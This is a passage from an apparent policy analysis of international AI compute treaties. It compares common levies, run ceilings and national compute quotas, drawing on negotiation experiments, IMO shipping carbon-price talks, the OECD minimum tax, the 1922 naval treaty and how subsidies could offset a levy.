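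The third form changes a selfish player's incentives, producing a small-scale version of Weitzman's countervailing force. Suppose a player gets back 0.4 for each unit anyone invests. If she invests one more unit on her own, she loses 0.6. If hers is the lowest proposal in a group of four and she raises it by one unit, everyone invests one more unit, so she pays 1 and gets back 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. With three participants she still gets back 1.2, but with only two she gets back 0.8 and would rather propose nothing.

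The table gives the average investment as a share of the best possible amount. In the last column, all four players had the same money and the same returns.

| What the players negotiated | Promises enforced | Promises not enforced | Identical players, promises enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player's own promise | 45% | 34% | 41% |
| A separate amount for each, agreed by all | 48% | 34% | 58% |
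| One minimum for all | 83% | 52% | 57% |

About as many players joined the negotiations over a single minimum (82%) as joined those over individual promises (83%). Only 43% of the groups that negotiated individual promises reached a deal, but those that did promised 87% of the best amount. The groups that negotiated a single minimum always reached an agreement, because the rules made the lowest proposal the agreed one. Governments have no such rule, and if they adopted one, any reluctant state could join and propose zero. Schmidt and Ockenfels recognize this problem and suggest that a few large economies, such as the United States, Europe, China and Japan, start without the rest.

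When the players were identical, equal shares were the obvious deal, and groups that bargained over separate amounts did as well as those with a single minimum (last column). A single number seems to help mainly by sparing unequal parties from haggling over their differences, so it would help less in an AI treaty between two similar powers than in one among 190 unequal states. The players were negotiating a minimum contribution, which could stand for a price or a quantity. The result therefore supports a run ceiling, which is the same for every state, about as well as it supports a common levy.

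The players earned about €20 each for 90 minutes. Experiments of this kind can show that the form of a negotiation changes what people do when everything else stays the same, but not that ministers would respond in the same way, and Schmidt and Ockenfels warn against that conclusion. The game was also less harsh than diplomacy in two ways. If every player invested 75 units, each ended at least 45 units better off than if nobody invested, so no player was like an oil exporter that loses from a successful deal. Players also could not punish each other outside the game.

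*A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* (Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt, 2022) came closer to real talks. Students at six German and Swiss universities represented ten countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, in a seven-hour conference. At each university, one committee negotiated national pledges and another negotiated a common carbon price. On average over 2030, 2040 and 2050, the price committees cut emissions by about 20% and the pledge committees by about 5%, but with just twelve committees, the difference was statistically significant only for 2050. In the price committees, 93% of countries backed the final deal, compared with 80% in the pledge committees.

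The researchers were surprised that the students playing Russia and Saudi Arabia often voted for a carbon price. These students feared that others would adopt a high price and tax imports from countries without one, so they offered their votes in exchange for a lower price. But the organisers had told the price committees that states had already agreed to have a common price, protected by a border tax, and that only its level was open. Real governments have found it much harder to reach that initial agreement.

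### A price on ships' emissions

Shipping looked like a good place to start because it produces about 3% of the world's greenhouse gases and a single UN body, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), writes the pollution rules for ships everywhere. In 2023 its members set a target of net-zero emissions by or around 2050. They then had to decide how to make shipowners pay.

The simplest proposal was a levy on every ton emitted. *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero* (Gabbatiss, 2025) reports that by April 2025, more than 60 countries with just over half of the world's fleet supported one. So did the International Chamber of Shipping, whose members own most commercial ships. But the chamber proposed a starting rate of $20 a ton, while the EU wanted $100 and the Pacific island states wanted at least $150.

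China, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and South Africa were among those who opposed any flat levy. Their group argued it would damage developing countries' exports and make food more expensive. A UN study commissioned by the IMO found that a levy of $150 to $300, with the revenue going to the poorest and smallest countries, would cost the world economy less than the other options, but Brazil and Saudi Arabia disputed the study's methods. China instead proposed limiting emissions per unit of fuel energy and letting ships that beat the limit sell credits to ships that missed it.

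According to one Swiss analysis, the levy's supporters probably had enough votes to win. But they preferred a broader agreement, and the committee's negotiated draft had already replaced the levy with a compromise based on credits. The compromise set two limits on fuel emissions and left most emissions free of charge. A ship that missed the easier limit would pay $380 for each ton of excess, and one that met only the easier limit would pay $100. The easier limit would tighten from 4% below the emissions of normal fuel in 2028 to 30% in 2035, and the harder one from 17% to 43%.

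On 11 April 2025 Saudi Arabia forced a vote on the IMO's carbon price and lost by 63 to 16. China, India and Brazil voted in favour, while Pacific island states abstained because they thought the deal too weak. The American delegation had walked out earlier in the week. The IMO approved the carbon price only after its members had given up on a single price for all emissions, which was supposed to make agreement easy.

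The approval was preliminary, and formal adoption was due that October. In August, four members of President Trump's cabinet called the plan "effectively a global carbon tax on Americans" (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, 2025). On 10 October, the US government said it was considering visa restrictions and other measures against countries that supported the plan (Mcarthur, 2025, *US Rejects UN's Global Carbon Tax Proposal*). The threats included tariffs and new port fees, according to the environmental news site Mongabay, and American delegates repeated them at the meeting.

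A week later, Saudi Arabia proposed adjourning for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. The 108 parties to the shipping pollution rules would have voted on adoption, but 27 other delegations could also vote on the adjournment. The April and October votes were on different questions, so the fall from 63 supporters to 49 does not show exactly how many governments gave way.

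The next session, from 27 April to 1 May 2026, produced a working group and another postponement. Nearly 100 delegations spoke, according to the IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee "back on track" towards consensus* (2026). The State Department took credit for the outcome in *U.S. Coalition Fractures Support For The IMO Global Carbon Tax* (Pigott, 2026), saying that American diplomats had forced the organisation to negotiate on proposals without the tax. In a diplomatic cable quoted in E&E News' *Trump delayed a global carbon tax*, the department said it would "not tolerate" a fund that spent the revenue on cutting the industry's emissions.

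The delayed vote was due on 4 December 2026 but did not take place. The working group had ended without a text, and several delegations now argued that the existing shipping treaty could not require payments, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). Members approved only a three-page outline as the basis for further talks. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) reported that Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, told them it was "not agreed text". The article also cites a *Financial Times* report that the head of the US Federal Maritime Commission had threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from supporting states.

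The outline would replace the two limits with one that splits into two at an unspecified later date. It would also let shipowners invest in clean-shipping projects instead of paying into the common fund, an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) notes that owners who miss their targets could then earn a return on these investments. Talks will resume in April 2027, and MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) gives 2029 as the earliest start for any price. The United States has offered a voluntary reward scheme instead.

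Most countries still backed the core design and a handful held it up, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). Dominguez defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing a decision would complicate later work on guidelines, verification and certification (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026). A majority can adopt a price, but governments must then collect it in their ports, and many of them trade heavily with the United States.

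The IMO has had less trouble agreeing on uniform limits. At the spring 2026 session that postponed the carbon price, members adopted a new control area covering much of the north-east Atlantic, where ships' fuel may contain no more than 0.10% sulphur. The comparison is imperfect, because cleaner air mainly benefits the coastal states that asked for the rule, whereas a cut in carbon emissions benefits everyone. Still, the same limit will apply to every ship in the area and no government has to accept a tax, advantages that a run ceiling would share.

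### The minimum tax on profits

Governments came much closer to a common price in corporate tax. For decades, countries had competed for multinational companies by lowering their rates. In October 2021, 136 of the 140 countries negotiating through the OECD agreed that multinationals with yearly revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15% on their profits wherever they earned them. Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka did not join.

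As in the Munich game, reluctant parties strongly influenced the rate. President Joe Biden's government had begun the year seeking 21%. Ireland, whose rate was 12.5%, refused to sign while the draft said "at least 15%", because it feared later increases. It joined only when negotiators deleted "at least".

The design made low rates pointless. Suppose a French company earns €100 million in a country that taxes profits at 5%. Leaving aside an allowance for staff and buildings, France may collect the €10 million needed to bring the rate up to 15%. If France does not, other countries where the company operates can. The low-tax country therefore gains nothing by staying at 5%. If it raises its own rate to 15%, it keeps the €10 million and the company pays no more. Once enough large economies adopt the rule, the others have a selfish reason to follow. The EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea have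 adopted it, most of them from 2024.

The United States had done more than any other country to revive the negotiations, but Congress never passed the law to carry out the deal. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump declared that it had no force in the United States. Republicans in Congress then drafted a tax increase on investors and companies from countries that applied the rule to American firms. In June 2025, the other members of the Group of Seven large economies agreed to exempt US-based multinationals, and Congress dropped the tax increase.

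More than 140 countries approved the exemption in January 2026 as part of the "side-by-side" package, so called because the American tax system would operate alongside the common one. Other governments may no longer top up the tax that a US-based group pays on profits in the United States or in a third country. The official reason is that the United States already has its own minimum taxes, though these do not apply the 15% rule country by country. The package also allows tax credits that reduce the effect of the minimum on other companies.

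Even so, a price treaty can end the lowest rates in other countries without full US participation. Countries may still apply their own 15% minimum to profits earned on their territory, including those of American companies. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one at 15% for large multinationals in 2025, and the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain adopted minimum taxes at the same rate. Ireland gets most of its corporation tax from foreign multinationals, many of them American. Its deputy prime minister, Simon Harris, expects the higher rate to bring in €5 billion next year and about €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

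The American exemption would matter more for AI. A compute levy could copy the design, so that if a laboratory trained a model in a country that charged less than the agreed rate, the laboratory's home government would collect the difference. If the levy copied the exemption too, a US laboratory would pay only on computing in other countries that charged the levy. It could avoid even that by building at home, where the leading American laboratories already have many of their largest sites. Ireland can tax Apple because Apple reports profits there, but a training run in Tennessee would give foreign governments nothing to tax.

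The American objection also differed from the one in the shipping talks. There, the United States objected to sending the money to an international fund, and a common levy whose revenue each state keeps would avoid that complaint. But governments keep the revenue from the minimum tax too. Washington refused to accept that foreign governments could collect tax it had chosen not to collect, and the agreement relies on that power to keep other countries from undercutting it.

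American policy could change again, since only a few years separated the government that promoted the 15% rate from the one that won the exemption. Kimberly Clausing, who served in Biden's Treasury while it was negotiating the deal, proposes bringing American corporate tax closer to international efforts in *The future of US international corporate tax reform* (2026). The possibility of such reversals would weaken a compute treaty, because other states would have to plan for the largest party leaving after the next election.

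### AI in the tax talks

The second part of the 2021 agreement would have let countries tax some of the profits that the largest multinationals, including the big technology companies, earn from customers within their borders. Negotiators published a treaty text in 2023, but governments missed their 2024 deadline for signing it, and it has not come into force. Meanwhile, several countries charge their own taxes on digital services. Canada dropped its tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it, while Britain and France have kept theirs.

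This dispute led the United States to refuse to discuss AI in the OECD talks, a position Treasury official Rebecca Burch set out in June 2026. In October, members asked the OECD for a plan to continue work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*. They have not agreed to include AI.

Developing countries have more influence at the United Nations, where governments are negotiating a broader tax convention alongside the draft protocol on technology companies. The United States walked out of those talks in February 2025. Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations* reported in August 2026 that some of the remaining governments want the convention to require members to renegotiate existing tax treaties that conflict with it. That requirement would not apply to countries that stayed out, so treaties with the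 United States would change only if Washington agreed.

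## Dividing compute quotas among unequal states

Negotiators can agree on one levy rate or one ceiling on individual runs without deciding how much computing each country should have, but national quotas require that decision. Weitzman pointed out that even governments ready to vote on a world total would disagree about the formula for dividing it. Compute would be harder to divide than carbon, because one country with a small share of the world's people holds most of it.

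Suppose country A uses 75 units of compute, country B uses 15 and all other countries together use 10. A has 4% of the world's people, B has 17% and the rest have 79%. All the countries agree to cut the total from 100 units to 80. The table shows how six rules would divide those 80 units.

| Rule | A | B | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present use, before the cap | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| Past use | 60 | 12 | 8 |
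| Population | 3.2 | 13.6 | 63.2 |
| Income | 20.8 | 13.6 | 45.6 |
| Equal percentage below a projected path | 50 | 15 | 15 |
| Parity between A and B | 36 | 36 | 8 |
| Need | 45.8 | 12.4 | 21.8 |

### What each rule favours

Dividing the cap by past use disrupts the least. Every country cuts by a fifth, and no hospital or bank loses more than a fifth of the computing it already relies on. A could wreck the treaty by refusing to sign, and it would find this rule the easiest to accept. Countries that started building compute late would lose out. Each person in A would get about 150 times as much compute as a person in the rest of the world, and the treaty would make that gap permanent. China would also object, because American export controls are one reason it has so little advanced compute, and a quota based on past use would give the United States a permanent right to the advantage those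 controls created.

Supporters of a population rule argue that everyone has an equal claim to a limited resource. The rule would cut A's compute use by 96% and give the other states more than six times what they use now. If states could trade quotas, A would buy back most of its compute at great expense. Cooper estimated that if emission rights had been allotted per head, at $100 a ton of carbon, the United States would have paid other countries about $130 billion a year. That was more than ten times its foreign aid budget at the time, and would have bought rights to 1.3 billion tons, most of what it emitted.

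A similar calculation for AI needs a unit, and researchers often use H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If the example's 100 units represent that capacity, A would have to buy 56.8 units, or 9.7 million H100-equivalents, to reach the 60 it would have had under past use. Nobody knows what a permit would cost, but at $5,000 a year for each H100-equivalent, A would pay about $49 billion a year. World capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year, so a cap set a year later at 80% of use would more than triple A's bill at the same permit price.

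Under an income rule, each country gets compute in proportion to the size of its economy, on the grounds that a larger economy has more work for AI to do. The table uses the American and Chinese shares of world output at market exchange rates, about 26% and 17%. Economists also compare economies by what money buys in each country, which puts the United States near 15% and China near 20%. On those figures A would get 12 units and B would get 16, so the two governments would also fight over which exchange rate to use. Poor countries get less compute under either measure than under a population rule.

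Negotiators could also base quotas on projected use instead of past use. The table assumes that without a treaty A's use would double to 150 units, while B and the rest would each reach 45. The cap of 80 is a third of that total, so each country gets a third of its projected use. This suits fast-growing countries, and everyone gives up the same proportion. But nobody can observe how much compute a country would have used without the treaty, so every government has a reason to exaggerate its plans. If B persuaded the others that it was heading for 90 units instead of 45, its quota would rise from 15 to about 25, and A's would fall from 50 to about 42.

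China's path would be especially hard to agree on. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, will be short of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia even if it smuggled in ten times what it can get from Chinese suppliers in 2028. American negotiators would cite such forecasts. Chinese negotiators would reply that these forecasts assume export controls stay in place, and would ask for the path their country would have followed without the controls.

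Parity, or equal limits for both countries, is the natural rule for two rivals who each fear the other's lead. It is easy to explain at home, and neither government has to admit to second place. But because the two countries start far apart, A would have to give up more than half of its present use, while B could more than double its own and still comply. The rest of the world, with 79% of the people, would get a tenth of the compute and would have no reason to sign a bargain the two rivals had made for themselves.

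A rule based on need would put hospitals, schools and scientific research first, in the spirit of the Bridgetown proposal for a basic level of computing power in every country. In the table, negotiators divide 20 of the 80 units by population, for basic uses, and the other 60 by past use. The rest of the world would more than double its compute, with most of the increase coming from A's share. Need is hard to define, however. Officials in A could argue, with some justification, that their economy needs the most compute because it already depends on AI more than any other.

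B's quota lies between 12 and 15 units under every rule except parity. A's ranges from 3.2 to 60, and the rest of the world's from 8 to 63.2. So A and the poorer countries would disagree about nearly every rule, while B could side with either of them without losing much of its quota. B would also have a strong reason to hold out for parity.

Negotiators can mix the rules. In the 1990s climate campaigners proposed "contraction and convergence", in which countries would start from their past emissions and move to equal emissions per head by a fixed date. Halfway through such a plan for compute, A would have 31.6 units, B 12.8 and the rest 35.6. No climate treaty has adopted contraction and convergence, and A would have even less reason to accept it for compute, since by then it would have lost more than half of its current compute.

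### How much compute each state has

The example is close to some published estimates. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, puts the US share of the world's most advanced AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15%, the European Union's at less than 5% and everyone else's at 5%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) has the same figures for the United States and China, based on a dataset of more than 500 systems that covers only part of the world's capacity.

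Other estimates of China's compute are lower. *America and China*, by Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution (Freedom Frequency), gives the United States roughly seven times China's capacity, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives it nine times. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, while five American companies owned more than 70%. If a treaty cut every country's compute by a fifth, China's quota would be 12 units on the first estimate and about 4 on the last.

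Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Epoch AI's ownership figures leave out chips smuggled into China and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, and a treaty would need a rule for both. If a Chinese laboratory rents an American company's data centre in Malaysia, negotiators could count the compute against the quota of China, the United States or Malaysia. If quotas were based on past use, China would want credit for its smuggled chips, but it could get that credit only by admitting that it had them.

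Even a single site is hard to measure from outside. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They counted cooling units in satellite photographs to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips probably filled them. They estimate that 81,000 H100-equivalents are now in operation, but think the true figure could be from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest site, has about 14 times as much compute. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

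The gap between the two sites is unlikely to close soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 H100-equivalents there in early 2028, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) projects 1.8 million in Tennessee a year earlier. Two sites are too few to establish the ratio between two countries, and the 14-to-1 figure is wider than most national estimates. Still, parity would require a large expansion. On Stanford HAI's world total, raising China from 15 units to 36 would take about 3.6 million more H100-equivalents, or 44 more campuses the size of Horinger. To supply them all with its 910C chip, Huawei would have to make about five times as many as it had sold by March 2026. China would need either many years or foreign chips to fill its quota, and until then it would hold a large surplus of quota, as Russia and Ukraine did under Kyoto.

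### Battleships in 1922

States have negotiated unequal limits on a strategic technology before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy accepted 175,000 tons each. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by proposing an immediate halt to building, so the ratio roughly followed the fleets that already existed.

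Japan's naval planners believed they needed a fleet 70% the size of America's to defend their home waters, but American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew that the Japanese government would settle for 60%. In return, Japan got an agreement that none of the three powers would build new fortifications or naval bases in much of the western Pacific, which made it harder for the American fleet to fight near Japan. Japan's navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, also recognised that his country would fall further behind in an unlimited race against a much larger economy.

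The treaty achieved its aims for about a decade. The powers scrapped dozens of ships and mostly stopped building battleships. But it did not limit the number of cruisers, so navies built those instead, up to the maximum size the treaty allowed. A 1927 conference failed to settle the matter because the Americans and the British could not agree. The 1930 London treaty limited cruisers and gave Japan slightly better ratios for some types of ship.

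By then many Japanese officers saw the ratios as a humiliation. Later that year a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who had pushed the London treaty through over the navy's objections. Hamaguchi died of his wounds in 1931. Japan demanded parity, the other two refused, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, whose limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

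Japan accepted an unequal naval ratio while the race looked unwinnable, and rejected it once its leaders thought they could do better. Quotas based on past compute use would give states A and B a ratio of 5:1, far harsher than the one Japan came to resent. States could also compete through better algorithms, which no compute quota counts, as naval powers did through cruisers.

### The American country limits of 2025

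The United States came close to imposing national compute quotas on most of the world by itself. In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule on exports of advanced AI chips that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy freely. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. The remaining countries, roughly 120 of them, were limited to about 50,000 advanced chips each for 2025 to 2027, and a government could double its limit by signing a security agreement with the United States. Trusted companies could apply for larger allowances, and American cloud companies could build data centers in these countries if they kept most of their capacity at home or in allied countries.

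Every country in the middle group had the same basic limit. This is a seventh possible way to divide quotas, and it favours small states. Switzerland and India could buy the same number of chips, although India has about 160 times as many people. Poland, Switzerland and Israel objected to being in the middle group. The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Commerce Department said it would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

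The same week, during Trump's visit to the Gulf, negotiation with one country replaced the general rule, as American and Emirati officials were discussing a deal for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The withdrawn limit would have allowed about 50,000 over three years. The limits would also have become outdated quickly. Horinger now has more computing power than the basic allowance for a country, and Colossus 2 has 22 times as much.

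The rule was not a treaty, and the United States never offered to limit itself. It shows that even a country that controls the supply of chips strains its relations with other countries by ranking them, and that its next government may decide the ranking is not worth the strain. Negotiators setting quotas would have to rank every country and get the lowest-ranked ones to agree.

### Paying the losers

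Economists' usual answer to an unfair division is to let countries trade their quotas. A would then use most of the world's compute under any allocation rule, because its firms would pay the most for it, and the rule would decide only who got the money. Weitzman shared Cooper's doubt that voters would accept the payments, since taxpayers' money would visibly go abroad. A treaty body could auction the permits so that governments stopped competing for free ones, but Weitzman noted that the result would be close to a tax.

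Trade can also fail if the seller cares about more than money. Suppose a unit of quota earns $60 for firms in A and $100 for firms in B. If the two countries were not rivals, A would sell at any price between those figures. Now suppose A's government thinks a sale would weaken its position by an amount it values at $100, while B's government values its improved position at $50. A would want at least $160 and B would pay at most $150, so there is no sale. Trade fails when the value the seller places on its weakened position exceeds the value the buyer places on its improved one by more than the ordinary profit from the sale, which is $40 here.

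American policy suggests that Washington reasons this way. The United States already forgoes billions of dollars in sales by refusing to let Nvidia sell its best chips to China. Parrack argues that America's real advantage is its lead in compute rather than its laboratories' lead of a few months, because more compute means more AI researchers, more experiments and more AI workers for the economy and the armed forces. A government that believed this would be unlikely to sell quota to Beijing. Under parity, B would probably be just as reluctant to sell its 21 spare units to A, because the sale would leave A with 57 units to B's 15 and end the equality that B had bargained for.

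Sales by other countries would also cause trouble, because the balance between the rivals would depend on who offered poorer countries the better deal. Under the population rule, the rest of the world would have about 55 more units than under past use. Buying them all would bring A to 58 units or B to 69. A treaty could limit how much quota any state may buy, but the rivals would then have to negotiate those limits and would be arguing over a ratio again.

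Poorer countries might benefit more from compute they could use than from quotas they could sell. Rich countries could put part of their quota into shared data centres under international inspection and give other countries free access for medicine, education and research. If A put 10 of its 60 units into such a pool, the rest of the world's usable compute would rise from 8 units to 18. Inspectors could also make sure nobody used the pool to train a dangerous model.

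Speed is another reason to prefer shared access. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, and that fast permits and grid connections matter more to investors than cheap power or tax breaks. A country where grid connections are slow could wait years to use its own quota, whereas its hospitals could use a shared data centre abroad as soon as they had an internet connection.

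The nearest precedent for shared compute is a bank of reactor fuel that the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps in Kazakhstan. A country that loses its normal supply for political reasons can buy from the bank, so it has less reason to build its own enrichment plant, which could also make material for bombs. When the agency's members discussed the idea in 2009, several developing countries objected, fearing they would lose the right to enrich uranium themselves. They would probably have the same worry about shared compute. The host of a data centre can cut off a foreign user much faster than a fuel supplier can shut down a reactor, and the United States has just restricted the chips that Chinese companies may rent abroad.

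China would want something else in return for accepting a smaller quota than the United States. In the naval treaty, Japan accepted the lower ratio partly in exchange for a promise about Pacific bases, which addressed its fear of attack as money could not. The closest equivalent for compute would be an American promise to let China buy advanced chips freely up to its quota. The United States would not have to give up any of its own compute, and China would gain a supply it cannot now count on. But the United States would be helping its rival fill the quota, and China would keep the chips if it later left the agreement.

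## How a state can cancel a levy with subsidies

A common levy avoids the fight over shares because every state charges the same rate and keeps the money. But a state can then return the money to whoever paid it. Suppose the levy costs the owner of a data centre $100 million a year. The government collects all of it and reports the sum to the other parties. It then gives the owner a $30 million grant, cuts its electricity bill by $30 million, forgives $20 million of property tax and overpays it by $20 million on a public contract. The owner is no worse off than before the treaty, although the government has charged the levy in full.

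If a state refunds the levy as a fixed sum, the owner still pays the levy on each extra hour of computing and so has a reason to compute less. That reason weakens or disappears if the support rises with the amount of computing, as it does with a cheaper electricity tariff.

A country could honour a carbon tax agreement while propping up the taxed industries by other means. *Trade, Policy Substitution, and International Carbon Tax Agreements* (Copeland, 2023) traces this idea to the economist Michael Hoel, who pointed it out in 1991. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener called it "fiscal cushioning" in 1999, and trade economists call it policy substitution. In *The Collapse of the Kyoto Protocol* (2001), the political scientist Victor thought coordinated taxes were better than Kyoto's permits in theory, but expected governments to add them to tax systems already full of distortions, which would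 make their effect hard to measure.

### Two states and a levy of 4

Two identical states use AI compute. If firms in one state use *x* units, they gain 10*x* − *x*²/2, so each further unit earns them 10 − *x*. Every unit used in either state also harms each state by 2, for example by slightly raising the risk of a disaster.

Without a levy, firms stop at 10 units, where another unit earns nothing. Each unit does a total harm of 4, so the two states together do best if firms stop at 6 units, where the next unit earns 4. A levy of 4 per unit achieves this. But a state that counts only the harm it suffers itself wants its firms to stop at 8 units, where the next unit earns 2. Once it has signed the treaty, it therefore charges the levy of 4 and quietly pays back 2 per unit.

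| What the states do | Compute in A | Compute in B | A's net gain | B's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither charges a levy | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| No treaty, each charges 2 for its own sake | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Both charge 4 and refund nothing | 6 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| Both charge 4, only A refunds 2 | 8 | 6 | 20 | 14 |
| Both charge 4 and refund 2 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |

When both states refund 2, which is half the levy, the treaty adds nothing, because each state would have charged the other half without a treaty.

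Gordon's general rule is that a state's gain from one more unit equals the levy minus the harm the state itself suffers. Under a levy of 4, a firm will use another unit only if the unit earns at least 4, and the firm pays 4 to its state's treasury. The state is 4 richer but suffers 2 of harm, so it gains 2, while the other state loses 2.

The more states share the harm, the more of the levy each is tempted to refund. Among ten equal states, each suffers a tenth of the harm and would like to refund nine tenths of the levy. If an AI disaster would harm everyone alive equally, the United States, with 4% of the world's people, would want to refund 96% of an ideal levy, and China about 83%. Their rivalry gives both countries a further motive to refund it.

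Gordon's rule also weakens one of Nordhaus's arguments for a tax, that governments would enforce it well because evasion costs them revenue. Gordon lists weak enforcement among the ways to offset a levy. When a firm evades the levy, the money stays in the country, and the extra computing benefits the country more than it harms it. Nordhaus's argument is stronger for governments that are short of money, since they would have to replace the revenue they gave up with other taxes. The two-state example leaves this out by treating a dollar as equally valuable to the firm and to the treasury.

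Copeland modelled two countries that have agreed on free trade and a carbon tax but can still subsidise production, to see how trade changes the temptation to do so. For goods that nobody trades, a small subsidy always benefits the country that pays it. A country that imports the good gains even more, because its subsidy also lowers the price it pays abroad and makes foreign producers cut back. An exporter may gain or lose, because the subsidy lowers the price of its exports. If AI services behave like other goods, countries that buy most of their AI from American companies would have the most to gain from subsidising their own, while the United States would lose some of its export earnings.

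### Why a limit holds

Now suppose each state had promised to use no more than 6 units and had issued permits for them. A permit would sell for 4, because that is what the last unit earns. If the government then paid firms 2 for every unit, they would bid the permit price up to 6 and still use 6 units. Copeland and Gordon both conclude that subsidies cannot undermine a quantity commitment as long as the state keeps it. Gordon adds that the state would look for the cheapest way to meet its target and would have no reason to distort its other policies.

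A state that wants 8 units can still bargain for a quota of 8 before it signs, as Russia and Ukraine did at Kyoto, or hide the extra computing afterwards. A run ceiling gives narrower protection against subsidies, which cannot make any run larger than the ceiling but can pay for more runs just below it.

Victor preferred a hybrid, in which governments set quantity limits but sell extra permits at an agreed price, so that permits never cost more than that. Subsidies would not affect emissions while permits cost less than the agreed price. Once permits reached it, governments would have to sell as many as firms wanted, and subsidies would increase emissions just as they do under a tax.

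### Tariffs and the minimum tax

Trade agreements offer the longest record of what governments do after they give up one policy tool and keep the rest. *Non-Tariff Barriers and Trade Liberalization* (Anderson 2000) used a theoretical model to show that governments have no reason to use other trade barriers while they can set tariffs freely, but gain one once they set tariffs cooperatively. *Trade Barriers as Outcomes from Two-Stage Games* (Gawande 1999) used such barriers between the United States and nine other developed countries to test an earlier theory of Copeland's.

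Copeland cites results by Gawande, and later ones by Nuno Limão and Patricia Tovar, as evidence that trade agreements have led governments to replace some policies with others. Limão and Tovar found that limits on tariffs made other trade barriers more likely and stricter, though not enough to cancel the tariff cuts. Other estimates come closer to a full offset. Quotas and product rules only roughly reproduce the effects of a tariff, but a rebate on each hour of chip use would have almost exactly the same effect as cutting a compute levy.

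The 15% minimum tax on company profits is a newer case. A plain tax cut below that rate achieves nothing, because other countries may collect the difference. But under the agreed rules, a credit that the government will pay out in cash within four years counts as extra income, not as a tax cut. Suppose a company earns €100 million, pays €15 million in tax and receives a €10 million credit. Under these rules, it has paid €15 million on €110 million of income, or 13.6%. Other countries can collect only the €1.5 million needed to reach 15%, so the company keeps €8.5 million of the credit.

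Several governments have designed credits to fit this rule. Ireland changed its research credit to qualify and raised it from 25% to 30% of spending in 2024, so that the credit would keep its value for companies facing the higher tax. Singapore introduced a refundable credit that covers up to half of some investment costs. Vietnam set up a fund at the end of 2024 that uses revenue from the minimum tax to support high-tech investors, which is close to collecting a levy and handing it back.

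Negotiators deliberately allowed refundable credits, which a company usually has to earn by spending money on research or equipment. That makes the credits easier to defend in a treaty meant to stop companies from shifting profits to tax havens. But if the treaty is meant to restrain AI development, a credit for building data centres would reward the activity the levy was supposed to discourage.

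### What AI data centres already receive

Governments could offset a compute levy with existing tools. Gordon's list of methods for offsetting a carbon tax includes tax breaks, cheap land, easy credit and lax rules on other kinds of pollution, and AI firms already benefit from several of these.

By 2025, more than 30 American states had exempted data-centre equipment from sales tax. Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, gave up about $930 million this way in the 2023 fiscal year. The federal tax law of July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of chips and servers in the year they buy them. The Department of Energy has offered data-centre developers land at federal sites such as Oak Ridge and Savannah River. In the summer of 2025, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

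By late 2025, Chinese provinces including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were reportedly cutting power bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. Shanghai and other cities give companies vouchers towards the cost of renting computing power. India pays up to 40% of what approved start-ups and researchers spend on AI chips, which amounts to a negative levy.

Governments give this support to attract jobs, build up an industry or keep pace with other countries. It is not fiscal offsetting yet, because there is no levy to offset, but it could cancel a large part of one without any new law. A company that buys $1 billion of chips in a state with a 6% sales tax saves $60 million through an exemption. If a treaty charged a levy of 10% of the chips' cost, the exemption would already cover 60% of it.

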